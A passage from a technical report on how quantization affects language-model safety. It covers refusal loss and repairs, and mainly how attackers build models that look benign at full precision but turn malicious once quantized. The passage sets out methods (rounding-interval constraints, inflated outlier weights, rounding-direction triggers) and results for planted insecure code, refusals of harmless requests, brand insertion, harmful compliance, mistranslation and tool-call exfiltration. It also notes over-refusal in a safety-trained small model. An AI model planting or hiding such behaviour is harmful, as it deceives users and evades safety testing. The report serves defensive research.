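A developer can also filter prompts instead of changing the quantized model. Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) describe a filter for small devices in *MOMAT*. It compares each prompt with stored harmful and harmless examples, grouped by topic. A small classifier then either passes the prompt to the quantized model or returns a prepared safe reply. They report that the filter matches leading defences without refusing harmless requests more often. It could protect a product whose maker controls the software, but not a downloadable model file, because anyone who runs the file can leave out the filter.

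### Quantization-aware training

Quantization-aware training simulates rounding while the model learns, so that training can compensate for it. OpenAI did something similar with gpt-oss, but published safety results for this approach are limited. One such method, LLM-QAT, made models less safe after training on ordinary conversations, which suggests that simulating rounding doesn't preserve refusals if the training data ignores them. Khan and Sohel's version for unlearning also erased the facts they meant to keep. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026), a study of bias in compressed models, proposes adding simulated rounding to instruction tuning or to training on human preferences, but leaves this to future work. Chen and colleagues also propose quantization-aware training designed for safety as future work.

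### Unfamiliar prompts and harmless ones

The repairs carry over to new prompts to some extent. Tan and colleagues took harmful prompts from one collection and tested on another, and Q-resafe reduced compliance with harmful requests even when its training prompts were harmless conversations. But the main tests of refusal in all these papers use direct harmful requests. Jailbreaks could give a different result, as they did for Kaya's 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B.

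Over-refusal is a larger gap in the evidence. Liu, Wee, Tan, Chen and their colleagues checked general ability with perplexity, knowledge tests or ratings of helpful answers. None of these measures whether a quantized model refuses harmless requests with alarming wording, as XSTest does. This is a real risk, since the small model that Yuan and Yuan taught to refuse also refused nearly all the safe XSTest prompts. Q-realign may be especially prone to over-refusal because the harmless prompts it uses to preserve behaviour are ordinary instructions, so its classifiers might label a safe question about killing a computer process as harmful.

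### Would a finer format do as well?

An ordinary 8-bit build is probably the simpler choice for someone with enough memory. Neither Kaya nor Abbas and colleagues found an overall loss of refusal at 8 bits. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) gives similar results for Gemma-7B-Instruct, one of the two models that Q-resafe repairs. On English prompts from MultiJail, a set of harmful requests, 92.9% of the model's replies were safe at full precision, 93.1% under LLM.int8() and 92.4% in an 8-bit floating-point format. Even the AWQ and GPTQ builds scored above 93%, so they showed no loss of safety on this test that needed repair.

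Chen and colleagues report an attack success rate of 19.2% under LLM.int8(), which Q-resafe lowered to 5.2%. Their results are hard to reconcile with those of the other studies, and the difference in test prompts may not fully explain the discrepancy.

Repairing a 4-bit model with Q-resafe adds substantially to its memory use. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a repaired 4-bit build of Llama-2-7B took up 3.5 GB, compared with 2.8 GB for the 4-bit AQLM and QLoRA builds and 6.0 GB for the 8-bit ones. A repair could therefore be useful on devices that can't hold an 8-bit model. The main alternative on those devices is a good ordinary 4-bit format such as Q4_K_M, which changed refusal little in Kadadekar's audit. None of the four repair and training methods has been compared with Q4_K_M.

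Storing weights at higher precision also doesn't protect a model from the effects of compressing its key-value (KV) cache. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* tested eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters and found that refusals began to collapse with a 6-bit cache in Qwen, but only at 2 bits in Gemma. Someone who chooses an 8-bit build for safety and then compresses the cache to save memory could lose the safety benefit.

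## How a model can be benign at full precision and malicious once quantized

The changes described so far were accidental, and nobody chose which refusals would break or which facts would return. But an attacker can plan for the rounding step during training and publish full-precision weights that behave well but become a malicious model when someone else quantizes them. Here, "quantization-triggered model" means a model built this way. Researchers also use the term "quantization-conditioned backdoor". A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker has chosen, in this case quantization.

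### What the attacker controls

In *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, Egashira and colleagues assume an attacker who can fine-tune an existing model and can read but not change the code of common quantization methods. The attacker uploads the full-precision weights to a model hub and has no control over whether or how users quantize them. The attacker expects many users to quantize the model because they have too little memory for the original, and so targets the methods built into popular software.

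In *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts*, Tian, Suya and colleagues (2021) describe three roles. A malicious trainer supplies the model. A tester, such as a model hub operator, examines the full-size model with good detection tools but doesn't know that anyone will compress it. A deployer compresses the model, confirms that it is still accurate, and relies on the tester for security. The tester and deployer both act reasonably, but nobody checks the security of the compressed model.

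*Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) explains why even a careful user may inspect only the full-precision version. Detection tools are built for full-precision weights, and some need internal values that file formats for phones don't expose. One original can also yield many quantized versions, and inspecting each of them multiplies the work.

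*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) contrasts backdoors triggered by quantization with the better-known kind, triggered by particular words in the prompt. Its example of the better-known kind is the "sleeper agents" of Hubinger and colleagues, which behave normally until the trigger appears in the input. Someone testing a sleeper agent already has the malicious weights and could in principle expose them by finding the trigger. After release, the attacker still has to get the trigger into the model's input.

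When quantization is the trigger, the attacker has trained the published weights to behave well even on prompts that produce malicious behaviour in the quantized copy. Searching for a secret phrase is therefore unlikely to help a tester. Once a user quantizes the model, ordinary requests can be enough to produce the behaviour. An attacker can also require both quantization and a trigger in the input, as most of the early attacks on image classifiers did.

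### From image classifiers to language models

Four research groups demonstrated the idea on image classifiers in 2021. Tian and colleagues trained networks to misclassify any picture containing a small white square, but only after compression to 8 bits. On average, the compressed networks assigned between 74% and almost 100% of the marked pictures to the class the attacker wanted, depending on the network and the data. Before compression, the networks classified at least 91% of the marked pictures correctly. Ma and colleagues achieved success rates close to 100% with TensorFlow Lite, Google's tool for running models on phones. They reported the problem to Google, whose team confirmed that adjusting the tool could not solve it, because the cause is the general design of post-training quantization. Pan and colleagues also reported a success rate of nearly 100%, in *Understanding the Threats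 of Trojaned Quantized Neural Network in Model Supply Chains* (2021).

In *Qu-ANTI-zation*, Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021) showed that quantization can trigger malicious behaviour without any mark on the pictures. They trained a network that classified 93.2% of pictures correctly at 32 bits but only 10.0% at 8 bits, the same as guessing among ten classes. An unaltered network of the same design scored 93.6% at both precisions. They also trained a network to fail on a single class. Quantization cut its accuracy on that class from 98.9% to 0%, while its accuracy on the other classes stayed at about 92%. Gaps this large don't seem to arise by chance. When Hong and colleagues added random noise to a network's weights in 40 trials, quantization lowered its accuracy by at most 13 points.

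Most of these groups trained the benign and the malicious behaviour at the same time, which Ma and colleagues found unstable. They instead trained the malicious behaviour first and then removed it from only the full-precision model. Egashira and colleagues adapted this approach to language models and presented the results at NeurIPS 2024. A language model gives an attacker more options than an image classifier does, because it can be trained to write insecure code, refuse requests or advertise a product.

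### Many originals, one quantized copy

The attack works because many full-precision models round to the same quantized model. The table shows this for the four-weight block from the start of the report, where the rounding steps are 0.1 wide.

| Version of the block | First weight | Second | Third | Fourth | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious model, full precision | 0.70 | 0.33 | −0.12 | 0.04 | 0.95 |
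| Repaired model, full precision | 0.70 | 0.26 | −0.06 | −0.04 | 0.86 |
| Quantized copy of either one | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |

Suppose a model adds up these four weights and misbehaves when the sum exceeds 0.88. Before quantization, only the malicious model misbehaves. But each weight in the repaired model has stayed inside its rounding interval, so quantizing that model gives a sum of 0.9 and the misbehaviour returns. A real model adds up thousands of products in each layer, so many small changes to the weights within their rounding intervals can together change its behaviour a great deal.

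Dardini and colleagues give a general definition. If *Q* is the quantizer and *M* a full-precision model, the models that share its quantized copy form the set

*E*(*M*) = {*M*′ : *Q*(*M*′) = *Q*(*M*)}

With a simple format and fixed scales, the full-precision models that quantize to the same weights form a box with one dimension per weight, and the box's length in each dimension is the length of that weight's rounding interval. Dardini and colleagues prove that two models in the same box can behave differently. They fix an input and pick a weight that affects the output and can move within its interval. Moving that weight within the interval changes the full-precision model's output without changing the quantized model.

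The change in output could be tiny, so the proof doesn't show that the box around a malicious model contains one good enough to pass a safety test. Egashira and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee this, and they rely on experiments to show that the attack usually works.

Their attack has three stages.

1. The attacker fine-tunes a model until it is malicious both at full precision and after quantization.
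2. The attacker calculates the rounding interval of every weight.
3. The attacker trains the malicious behaviour out of the full-precision model while keeping every weight inside its interval.

For LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4, the third stage is guaranteed to leave the quantized copy unchanged. In these formats, a weight's stored value depends only on the weight and its block's scale, and the scale depends only on the largest weight in the block. If the largest weight stays fixed and the others stay inside their intervals, every stored value stays the same. More complex formats choose the scale from all the weights in a block, so an attacker can't calculate exact intervals for them. The guarantee also assumes that nobody alters the weights before quantizing them, which is why adding noise can work as a defence.

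The third stage resembles the failed unlearning described earlier, but here the attacker causes the failure deliberately by letting no weight cross a rounding boundary. Egashira and colleagues confirmed that this restriction is essential by repairing StarCoder-1b, a small code-writing model, with and without it. With the restriction, the full-precision model wrote secure code at least 53.2 percentage points more often than any of its quantized copies. Without it, the most secure quantized copy wrote secure code 3.6 points more often than the full-precision model.

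An attacker usually doesn't know which quantization format people will choose. Egashira and colleagues therefore kept each weight within the overlap of its intervals for LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4, so one published model became malicious when quantized with any of the three.

Targeting a single format is much less reliable, because the attack can weaken sharply in other formats. Dardini and colleagues prepared a translation model, NLLB-200-1.3B, to swap "friend" and "foe" only when quantized to 8 bits. It swapped 84.0% of these terms at 8 bits, 46.3% in NF4 and 5.1% in FP4. Another translation model, M2M100-1.2B, swapped 86.4% at 8 bits and 5.5% in NF4.

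### Insecure code

In the first of their three demonstrations, Egashira and colleagues built models that wrote insecure code after quantization. They used the same four kinds of Python vulnerability to train the models and to choose the test prompts. They checked the completions with a program that analyses code without running it. The table shows the percentage of completions without a vulnerability.

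| Model | Original, full precision | Attacked, full precision | Attacked, LLM.int8() | Attacked, FP4 | Attacked, NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1b | 64.1 | 79.8 | 23.5 | 25.7 | 26.6 |
| StarCoder-3b | 70.5 | 82.6 | 2.8 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| StarCoder-7b | 78.1 | 77.1 | 12.7 | 19.3 | 16.1 |
| Phi-2 | 78.2 | 98.0 | 18.5 | 17.9 | 22.2 |

In three of the four models, the attacked version was more secure at full precision than the original. An attacker could advertise this improvement, giving users who want secure code a reason to pick the dangerous model. The figures apply to prompts that invite one of the four vulnerabilities, so they don't mean that 97% of all code from the 8-bit StarCoder-3b would be insecure.

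Quantizing to 8 bits does not protect against this attack, although it looked like the cautious choice for avoiding accidental damage. The narrower rounding intervals at 8 bits leave the attacker much less room for the repair, but that was still enough to hide the behaviour. In all three StarCoder models, the 8-bit copy was the least secure, probably because finer rounding reproduces the malicious model from the first stage more faithfully.

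### Refusals and a planted brand name

The other two demonstrations used general-purpose models and 1,500 ordinary instructions. In one, the quantized model was meant to refuse harmless requests with a plausible reason, and GPT-4 judged whether it did. In the other, it was meant to mention McDonald's, which a text search could detect. The table gives the percentage of replies that showed the planted behaviour.

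| Model | Planted behaviour | Original, full precision | Attacked, full precision | Attacked, LLM.int8() | Attacked, FP4 | Attacked, NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | Refusal | 0.5 | 0.7 | 24.9 | 23.4 | 29.3 |
| Gemma-2b | Refusal | 0.2 | 0.7 | 25.9 | 39.1 | 30.5 |
| Phi-2 | Brand name | 0.1 | 0.1 | 43.4 | 35.7 | 45.3 |
| Gemma-2b | Brand name | 0.0 | 0.1 | 74.5 | 74.7 | 65.9 |
| Phi-3-mini | Brand name | 0.1 | 0.3 | 72.3 | 46.7 | 51.2 |

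At full precision, the planted behaviour was almost as rare as in the original models. In Gemma-2b, quantization raised refusals of harmless requests to as much as 39.1% and mentions of McDonald's to as much as 74.7%.

Egashira and colleagues tested the original models only at full precision, so their results don't rule out that ordinary quantization contributed to the gap. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks*, tested quantized versions of a different model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, without an attack. These versions mentioned McDonald's in fewer than 0.1% of replies and declined at most 2% of harmless requests.

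Song and colleagues repeated the 2024 attack on this model, with weaker results than Egashira and colleagues had obtained on Gemma-2b. The quantized copies mentioned the brand in 23% to 25% of replies and refused 18% to 25% of harmless requests. Song and colleagues' own version of the attack raised the rates to 69% to 76% for brand mentions and 63% to 73% for refusals. How well an attack works therefore depends on the model and the training method, and the 2024 figures are not an upper limit.

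### What a leaderboard would show

Public leaderboards rank models by their scores on general tests. Egashira and colleagues used two such tests, MMLU (a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge) and TruthfulQA. The ranges in the table cover the three quantized formats.

| Model and planted behaviour | MMLU, original | MMLU, attacked, full precision | MMLU, attacked, quantized | TruthfulQA, original | TruthfulQA, attacked, full precision | TruthfulQA, attacked, quantized |
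|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, insecure code | 56.8 | 53.8 | 49.2–51.1 | 41.4 | 40.8 | 35.7–36.9 |
| Phi-2, refusal | 56.8 | 53.8 | 51.5–52.2 | 41.4 | 49.3 | 51.2–53.2 |
| Phi-2, brand name | 56.8 | 55.1 | 51.6–52.6 | 41.4 | 53.0 | 51.6–54.4 |
| Gemma-2b, refusal | 41.8 | 36.2 | 31.7–35.9 | 20.3 | 20.7 | 17.4–22.0 |
| Gemma-2b, brand name | 41.8 | 36.0 | 32.9–34.7 | 20.3 | 19.5 | 19.5–21.1 |
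| Phi-3-mini, brand name | 70.7 | 70.6 | 66.8–69.7 | 64.8 | 63.7 | 54.9–64.3 |

A leaderboard normally tests the weights that someone uploads, so the full-precision scores matter most. The largest drop at full precision was nearly 6 points on MMLU, for Gemma-2b. Ordinary fine-tuning on the clean examples from the repair stage lowered the same model's score by 3 points, so someone comparing scores would see a slightly disappointing fine-tuned model and no sign of an attack.

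Even testing the quantized copies might not reveal the attack. In two of the Phi-2 attacks, the malicious copies scored roughly 10 to 13 points higher on TruthfulQA than the original model. Clean fine-tuning raised the score by a similar amount, so the gain probably came from learning to follow instructions.

The StarCoder models are weaker evidence that benchmarks miss the attack. Every version scored between 24% and 29% on MMLU, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so there was hardly any general knowledge for the attack to damage. Their results on programming tests are more informative. Before the attack, StarCoder-3b solved 20.2% of the problems on one test. The attacked version solved 23.6% at full precision and about 20% once quantized, even though nearly all the code the quantized version wrote on the security test was vulnerable.

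Some planted behaviours do lower scores on these benchmarks. When Song and colleagues used the 2024 method to make Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct comply with harmful requests, its TruthfulQA score fell from 51.5 to 44.7 at full precision and to about 35 in the quantized copies. The 7-point drop in the uploaded model might make a careful user suspicious, but they couldn't tell from it what was wrong.

### Safety-trained models

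Phi-3-mini had been safety-trained before Egashira and colleagues attacked it, but it was no more resistant than the other models. Its 8-bit copy mentioned McDonald's in 72.3% of replies. This is a weak test of safety training, though, because naming a restaurant isn't harmful, and safety training teaches a model to decline harmful requests.

Song and colleagues attacked Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct so that it would comply with harmful requests once quantized. With the 2024 method, the attacked model complied with 5.4% of the 520 AdvBench requests at full precision, 82.1% in LLM.int8(), 85.4% in FP4 and 88.9% in NF4. The unmodified model complied with at most 4.8% in any format. With Song and colleagues' own method, the attacked model complied with 2.5% at full precision, slightly below the unmodified model's 3.3%, and 96.2% in NF4. Someone who tested the uploaded weights only at full precision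 could conclude that the attacker had made the model safer.

Song and colleagues counted every reply without a stock refusal phrase as compliance, so these rates may include gibberish or refusals in unusual wording. But they had trained the model on harmful answers, so real compliance is the most likely explanation for a rise of this size. Dong, Li and Guo (2025) also attacked refusal directly, in *Durable Quantization Conditioned Misalignment Attack on Large Language Models*. They report that the vulnerability can persist even if a user fine-tunes the downloaded model before quantizing it.

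### Translation and tool use

Some harmful changes affect only a few words. In a second set of tests, Dardini and colleagues trained NLLB-200-1.3B and M2M100-1.2B so that, once quantized, they would confuse friendly and hostile forces when translating military messages from English into Ukrainian. At full precision, neither model reversed any of the terms for these forces. NLLB reversed 56.0% of them at 8 bits and 82.3% in NF4, while M2M100 reversed 83.3% at 8 bits and 85.0% in NF4.

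The attack lowered the full-precision models' scores on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches a reference, by 5 to 6 points. A strict buyer might notice the drop. Dardini and colleagues used another language model to generate the messages, and they warn that the regular wording may have made the swap easier to learn.

Planted behaviours are more dangerous in models that use software tools, because a program may carry out a tool call before anyone reads it. In *AGENTQ*, Liu and Yan (2026) tested six models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights. The planted behaviours were calling an unnecessary diagnostic tool, copying an identifier from the prompt into a tool call, and recommending a particular travel company. Each required both quantization and a trigger in the input. None appeared at full precision. After quantization, they appeared in 76% to 100% of the triggered cases, counting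 only the format in which the attack worked best for each model and task. In a simulated banking task, a quantized model copied account details into an outgoing payment in every trial, while the full-precision version never did.

Liu and Yan found that the 2024 method planted the behaviour in these models but damaged their ability to use tools. On harmless inputs, a quantized model made about five tool calls when one was needed, a fault that ordinary testing would catch. Liu and Yan had to adapt the method before the quantized models were useful enough for anyone to want them.

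### Why large weights make a model easier to attack

The insecure-code attack created a gap of up to 80.1 points between the full-precision and quantized versions of Phi-2, but only up to 56.3 points for StarCoder-1b. Looking for an explanation in the weights, Egashira and colleagues found that Phi-2 has a larger share of large weights and rounding intervals almost twice as wide as StarCoder-1b's.

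The largest weight in a block sets the step size for the others, so doubling it doubles the range within which an attacker can adjust them without changing the quantized copy. In the example block, a first weight of 1.40 would let the second lie anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5 and still round to 0.4. The wider range makes the third stage more likely to produce a full-precision model that behaves well.

The mechanism is sound, but comparing two models can't show how much it matters in practice, because Phi-2 and StarCoder-1b also differ in size and training data, and Phi-2 wrote more secure code to begin with. The largest gap was 79.8 points in StarCoder-3b, nearly the same as in Phi-2, and 64.4 in StarCoder-7b, so vulnerability doesn't simply rise or fall with the number of weights. A better test would measure interval widths in many models and attack each model in the same way. The later attack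 in *Widening the Gap* supports the idea that large weights are dangerous, since it adds them on purpose so that other weights round to zero.

Egashira and colleagues suggest that developers could make their models harder to attack by keeping weights small during training. That might protect a model from someone who changes the developer's weights only slightly, but it would do little against an attacker who can enlarge some weights first.

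### Model size, choice of behaviours and real use

The models in the 2024 experiments had between about 1 and 7 billion weights. Egashira and colleagues lacked the computing resources to test models with 70 billion, and Liu and Yan tested models with up to 9 billion. The guarantee for simple formats applies to each weight separately, so it would hold at any size, but it is unknown whether the repair would work as well in a much larger model.

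The researchers chose behaviours they could count. A planted brand name is easy to find with a text search, but users would also notice it quickly if it appeared in most replies. Insecure code is closer to what a real attacker might want, because it can go unnoticed for a long time. A rarer or subtler behaviour would be harder to detect but also harder to measure, and these experiments provide little evidence of how reliably an attacker could produce one.

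Research groups produced all of the attacked models. Liu and Yan say they don't claim that any particular public model is poisoned, and the experiments give no evidence that anyone has used the method against real users. The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because few people have been in a position to find one. Egashira and colleagues reported in 2024 that thorough testing of quantized versions was absent from popular model-sharing platforms.

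## Attacks on GGUF, GPTQ and AWQ, and attacks by whoever does the quantizing

The 2024 attack depends on exact rounding intervals, which an attacker can calculate for LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4. Most ready-made builds use other methods, such as GGUF's k-quants, GPTQ and AWQ. Until 2025 it was unclear whether the same kind of attack could work on them, and there was good reason to think it might not.

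A k-quant divides the weights into groups of 16 or 32. For each group, the program tries several scales and keeps the one with the smallest total rounding error, counting errors on some weights more heavily than on others. Some types also add an offset. Without these refinements, the best scale for weights *x* that round to the whole numbers *q* is

*s* = Σ*xq* / Σ*q*²

The four weights in the example block, 0.70, 0.33, −0.12 and 0.04, round to 7, 3, −1 and 0, which gives a scale of 6.01/59, or 0.1019. If an attacker changes the second weight from 0.33 to 0.27, the whole numbers stay the same but the scale falls to 0.0988. This lowers the first weight's quantized value from 0.713 to 0.692, even though the first weight itself has not changed. Under the simpler rule, where the largest weight alone sets the scale, the same change did not affect the quantized copy.

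How far one weight can safely move therefore depends on all the others in its group, so an attacker can't calculate a separate interval for each weight. GPTQ and AWQ add another obstacle because their results also depend on sample text the attacker may not know.

### Approximate intervals for GGUF

In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira and colleagues solved the problem by giving up the guarantee that every stored value stays the same. A malicious behaviour can survive if most of the values do, so they needed only intervals that usually preserve them. They let each weight move between its original value and its quantized value. For example, a weight of 0.33 that rounds to 0.30 could end up anywhere between the two. Moving it towards 0.30 shrinks the rounding error, and the quantizer then usually arrives at the same stored value.

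These approximate intervals are narrow but still wide enough for the attack to work. For LLM.int8() and NF4, where Egashira and colleagues could also calculate the exact intervals, the approximate ones were three to four times narrower on average. A Qwen2.5-3B model attacked through NF4 wrote secure code 77.8% of the time at full precision with approximate intervals and 82.6% with exact ones, both above the original model's 69.3%.

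The main experiments covered Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, and used the same three planted behaviours as in 2024. For each behaviour, Egashira and colleagues made one model that targeted nine GGUF types at once. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B as percentages. The last column gives the MMLU score of the model built to write insecure code.

| Version | Code without a vulnerability | Harmless requests refused | Replies naming McDonald's | MMLU |
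|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, full precision | 71.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 65.9 |
| Attacked, full precision | 100.0 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 65.6 |
| Attacked, Q2_K | 23.1 | 26.6 | 25.1 | 52.5 |
| Attacked, Q3_K_S | 11.3 | 21.1 | 23.9 | 59.8 |
| Attacked, Q3_K_M | 27.3 | 24.6 | 57.9 | 62.5 |
| Attacked, Q3_K_L | 25.0 | 31.7 | 62.1 | 63.8 |
| Attacked, Q4_K_S | 44.4 | 24.0 | 79.1 | 64.5 |
| Attacked, Q4_K_M | 36.1 | 23.4 | 77.1 | 64.8 |
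| Attacked, Q5_K_S | 36.7 | 22.6 | 85.9 | 65.4 |
| Attacked, Q5_K_M | 32.6 | 22.1 | 82.7 | 65.5 |
| Attacked, Q6_K | 30.8 | 23.5 | 55.9 | 65.5 |

The paper's headline figures are the largest gaps between full precision and a quantized build across nine formats: 88.7 points for insecure code (Q3_K_S), 85.0 for the brand name (Q5_K_S) and 30.1 for refusals of harmless requests (Q3_K_L). The smallest gaps were 55.6, 23.0 and 19.5 points respectively, so the attack worked in every format, but its effect varied widely.

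Ordinary quantization can't account for these gaps. When Egashira and colleagues quantized a Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on clean data, its builds mentioned McDonald's in 0.1% of replies and refused fewer than 1% of harmless requests in all nine formats. But the low MMLU score at Q2_K is an ordinary effect of 2-bit rounding, since the clean model's Q2_K build scored 52.3.

Q4_K_M, which changed refusal little in Kadadekar's audit, gave no protection here. The attack worked even better when it targeted Q4_K_M alone, with the quantized model writing secure code only 20.0% of the time and naming McDonald's in 86.9% of its replies. Using more bits didn't help much either. Each extra bit halves the width of the approximate intervals, but an attack that targeted only Q6_K still produced a model that went from 100% secure code at full precision to 19.0% once quantized.

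The attack failed only where the build was useless anyway. The 2-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B scored zero on MMLU and on both programming tests, with or without the attack. It also scored 100% for secure code, because it wrote no working code that could contain vulnerabilities.

### The honest uploader

The third party who makes and uploads a GGUF build may have no part in the attack. They can download a full-precision model that looks good, convert it correctly with the standard llama.cpp tool, and unknowingly share a malicious build.

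Downloading only from well-known uploaders therefore doesn't protect a user, because an honest uploader can unknowingly quantize an attacked original. Uploaders tend to offer a range of sizes, but one attacked original can yield nine malicious types, so choosing a different file from the same page wouldn't help. However, unlike a copy quantized at load time, the malicious file exists before anyone uses it, so the uploader or the model hub could test it.

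The results may not fully apply to downloadable files made with an importance matrix. The matrix changes how the program weighs errors, which can change the scales, so an attacker's approximate intervals might preserve fewer of the stored values.

### Refusals that disappear after quantization

The GGUF attack can also make a model stop refusing harmful requests. Egashira and colleagues tested this on four instruction-tuned models with 300 harmful instructions. A judge model rated the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5, and the table gives the percentage rated 4 or 5.

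| Model | Original, full precision | Attacked, full precision | Attacked, Q4_K_M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 20.0 | 4.3 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.3 | 0.0 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.7 | 14.7 | 93.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.0 | 8.0 | 93.7 |

The quantized models seemed normal in other respects. They refused at most 0.5% of harmless requests, and their MMLU scores were no more than 1.3 points below the originals'.

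Two other attacks do the same in LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4: Q-Misalign, from *Durable Quantization Conditioned Misalignment Attack on Large Language Models*, and the adversarial contrastive learning of Song and colleagues. For *ReQOR*, a paper on defences, Seo, Park and Park (2026) rebuilt both of these and the 2024 attack on four models. They used 150 AdvBench requests and a judge model that counted a reply only if it gave substantive help with the harmful request. This test is stricter than the one Song and colleagues used for their own figures, which searched for stock refusal phrases. The table shows the percentage of requests each model carried out, first at full precision and then after quantization, averaged over the three formats.

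| Model | 2024 attack | Q-Misalign | Adversarial contrastive learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.0 → 85.1 | 2.9 → 78.0 | 9.3 → 89.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.0 → 88.9 | 1.8 → 84.2 | 0.0 → 91.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0 → 82.0 | 3.8 → 82.9 | 14.9 → 88.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 → 86.2 | 0.7 → 85.1 | 5.1 → 91.1 |

All three attacks removed most refusals, and the oldest was almost as effective as the newest. Adversarial contrastive learning had a clearer advantage at planting other behaviours. Models attacked with it named McDonald's in 55% to 99% of replies after quantization, depending on the model, compared with 16% to 38% for the 2024 attack.

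It also did more visible damage in these tests. The Gemma 2 2B model meant to comply with harmful requests when quantized to NF4 scored 25.1% on MMLU at full precision, no better than guessing. The Gemma 2 2B version meant for 8-bit quantization complied with two-thirds of the harmful requests even before quantization, so Seo and colleagues left it out of their averages. An ordinary benchmark or a refusal test on the uploaded weights would have ruled out both models.

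### Very large weights

Approximate intervals are less reliable outside GGUF. Egashira and colleagues also tried them on 4-bit builds of Qwen2.5-1.5B made with GPTQ and HQQ, a method that needs no sample text. The share of secure code fell from 88.4% at full precision to 13.0% under HQQ, and from 96.0% to 42.6% under GPTQ. But the brand name appeared in only about 1% of replies under either method, compared with 40.2% in the GGUF build.

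*Widening the Gap*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, describes an attack that doesn't depend on intervals. It reports high success rates for three planted behaviours against AWQ, GPTQ and GGUF's i-quants. (It also states that earlier attacks consistently failed on such methods, which is too strong in view of the insecure-code result for GPTQ.)

The attack deliberately causes the outlier problem that Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues described. If an attacker raises the largest weight in the example block from 0.70 to 7.0, the steps widen from 0.1 to 1.0. The other three weights are then less than half a step from zero, so they round to zero.

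| Weight | Quantized value if the largest weight is 0.70 | Quantized value if the largest weight is 7.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest | 0.7 | 7.0 |
| 0.33 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| −0.12 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| 0.04 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

An attacker can therefore predict which weights quantization will erase without knowing the exact rounding rule. If those weights suppressed a harmful behaviour, the behaviour appears in the quantized copy. The same attack can therefore work against methods that choose their scales quite differently, as long as an extreme weight leaves too little precision for its neighbours. Unlike the interval attacks, this attack leaves conspicuously large weights in the published file.

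Seo and colleagues repeated the attack with the original code, giving each quantized model 150 prompts. The table shows how often the planted behaviour appeared, as a percentage. It never appeared at full precision.

| Model and planted behaviour | LLM.int8() | NF4 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, brand name | 96.0 | 74.7 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, refusal of harmless requests | 60.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
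| Qwen2.5-7B, compliance with harmful requests | 71.3 | 66.0 | 75.3 |

Eight of the nine combinations worked, with a mean success rate of 68.17% across those eight and 60.6% across all nine. General ability barely fell in the eight that worked, with mean MMLU scores of 64.5% at full precision and 63.4% after quantization.

The replication confirms that the mechanism works in models of up to 7 billion weights, but it tested only three simple formats, and the 2024 attack had already worked on all of them. *Widening the Gap* is still the only evidence for the more important claim that the attack also works on AWQ, GPTQ and i-quants.

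### When the quantizer is the attacker

In all the attacks so far, the attacker publishes the original model and someone else quantizes it. Dardini and colleagues distinguish an outsider, who has to guess which format people will use, from an insider at a vendor or integrator, who knows the format in advance. The insider's task is easier because attacks aimed at a single format usually work better in that format. In the GGUF experiments, for example, aiming at Q6_K alone raised the rate of brand mentions in that format from 55.9% to 80.5%. The insider still has to tamper with the full-precision model and leaves the quantizer unchanged.

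An attacker who controls the quantizer can add a backdoor without altering the original model. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates such an attack, called QuRA. In the paper's scenario, a developer sends a trained model and some sample data to a quantization service, or runs an open-source tool with malicious code hidden in it. To show that people do tamper with software tools, the paper cites an attack on Python packages that affected more than 170,000 users.

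QuRA exploits the choice between rounding up and rounding down. A weight of 0.33 can become 0.3 or 0.4, and the nearer value isn't always better, because errors in different weights can cancel out. Some legitimate quantizers therefore choose each rounding direction to change the model's outputs as little as possible. QuRA does this too, but it also chooses directions that make the model give the attacker's answer whenever the input contains a trigger. Every quantized weight stays within one step of its original, as in ordinary quantization. The attacker still has many combinations to choose from, since with two options per weight, even 100 weights can be rounded in about 10³⁰ ways.

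Chen and colleagues tested QuRA on image classifiers and on BERT-base, an early language model with about 110 million weights, which they trained to classify text. The trigger for BERT was the phrase "kidding me!" at the start of the input. The table shows accuracy on normal inputs and the percentage of triggered inputs that the model assigned to the attacker's chosen class.

| Task | Accuracy, ordinary 4-bit | Accuracy, QuRA 4-bit | Trigger success, original | Trigger success, QuRA 4-bit | Trigger success, QuRA 8-bit |
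|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 85.3 | 84.9 | 15.2 | 100.0 | 99.2 |
| IMDb | 90.8 | 90.8 | 9.6 | 85.2 | 70.6 |
| Twitter | 92.5 | 93.3 | 12.4 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| BoolQ | 71.1 | 72.2 | 27.1 | 98.0 | 99.2 |
| RTE | 63.7 | 62.8 | 49.4 | 99.6 | 73.1 |
| CB | 69.2 | 67.9 | 29.5 | 100.0 | 94.2 |

At 4 bits, the attack hardly affected accuracy. Some of the success rates overstate its effect, because many tasks have only two classes and the original model already put some triggered inputs in the target class (49.4% of them on RTE, for instance). The results for image classifiers at 4 bits were similar, with success rates between 78% and 100%.

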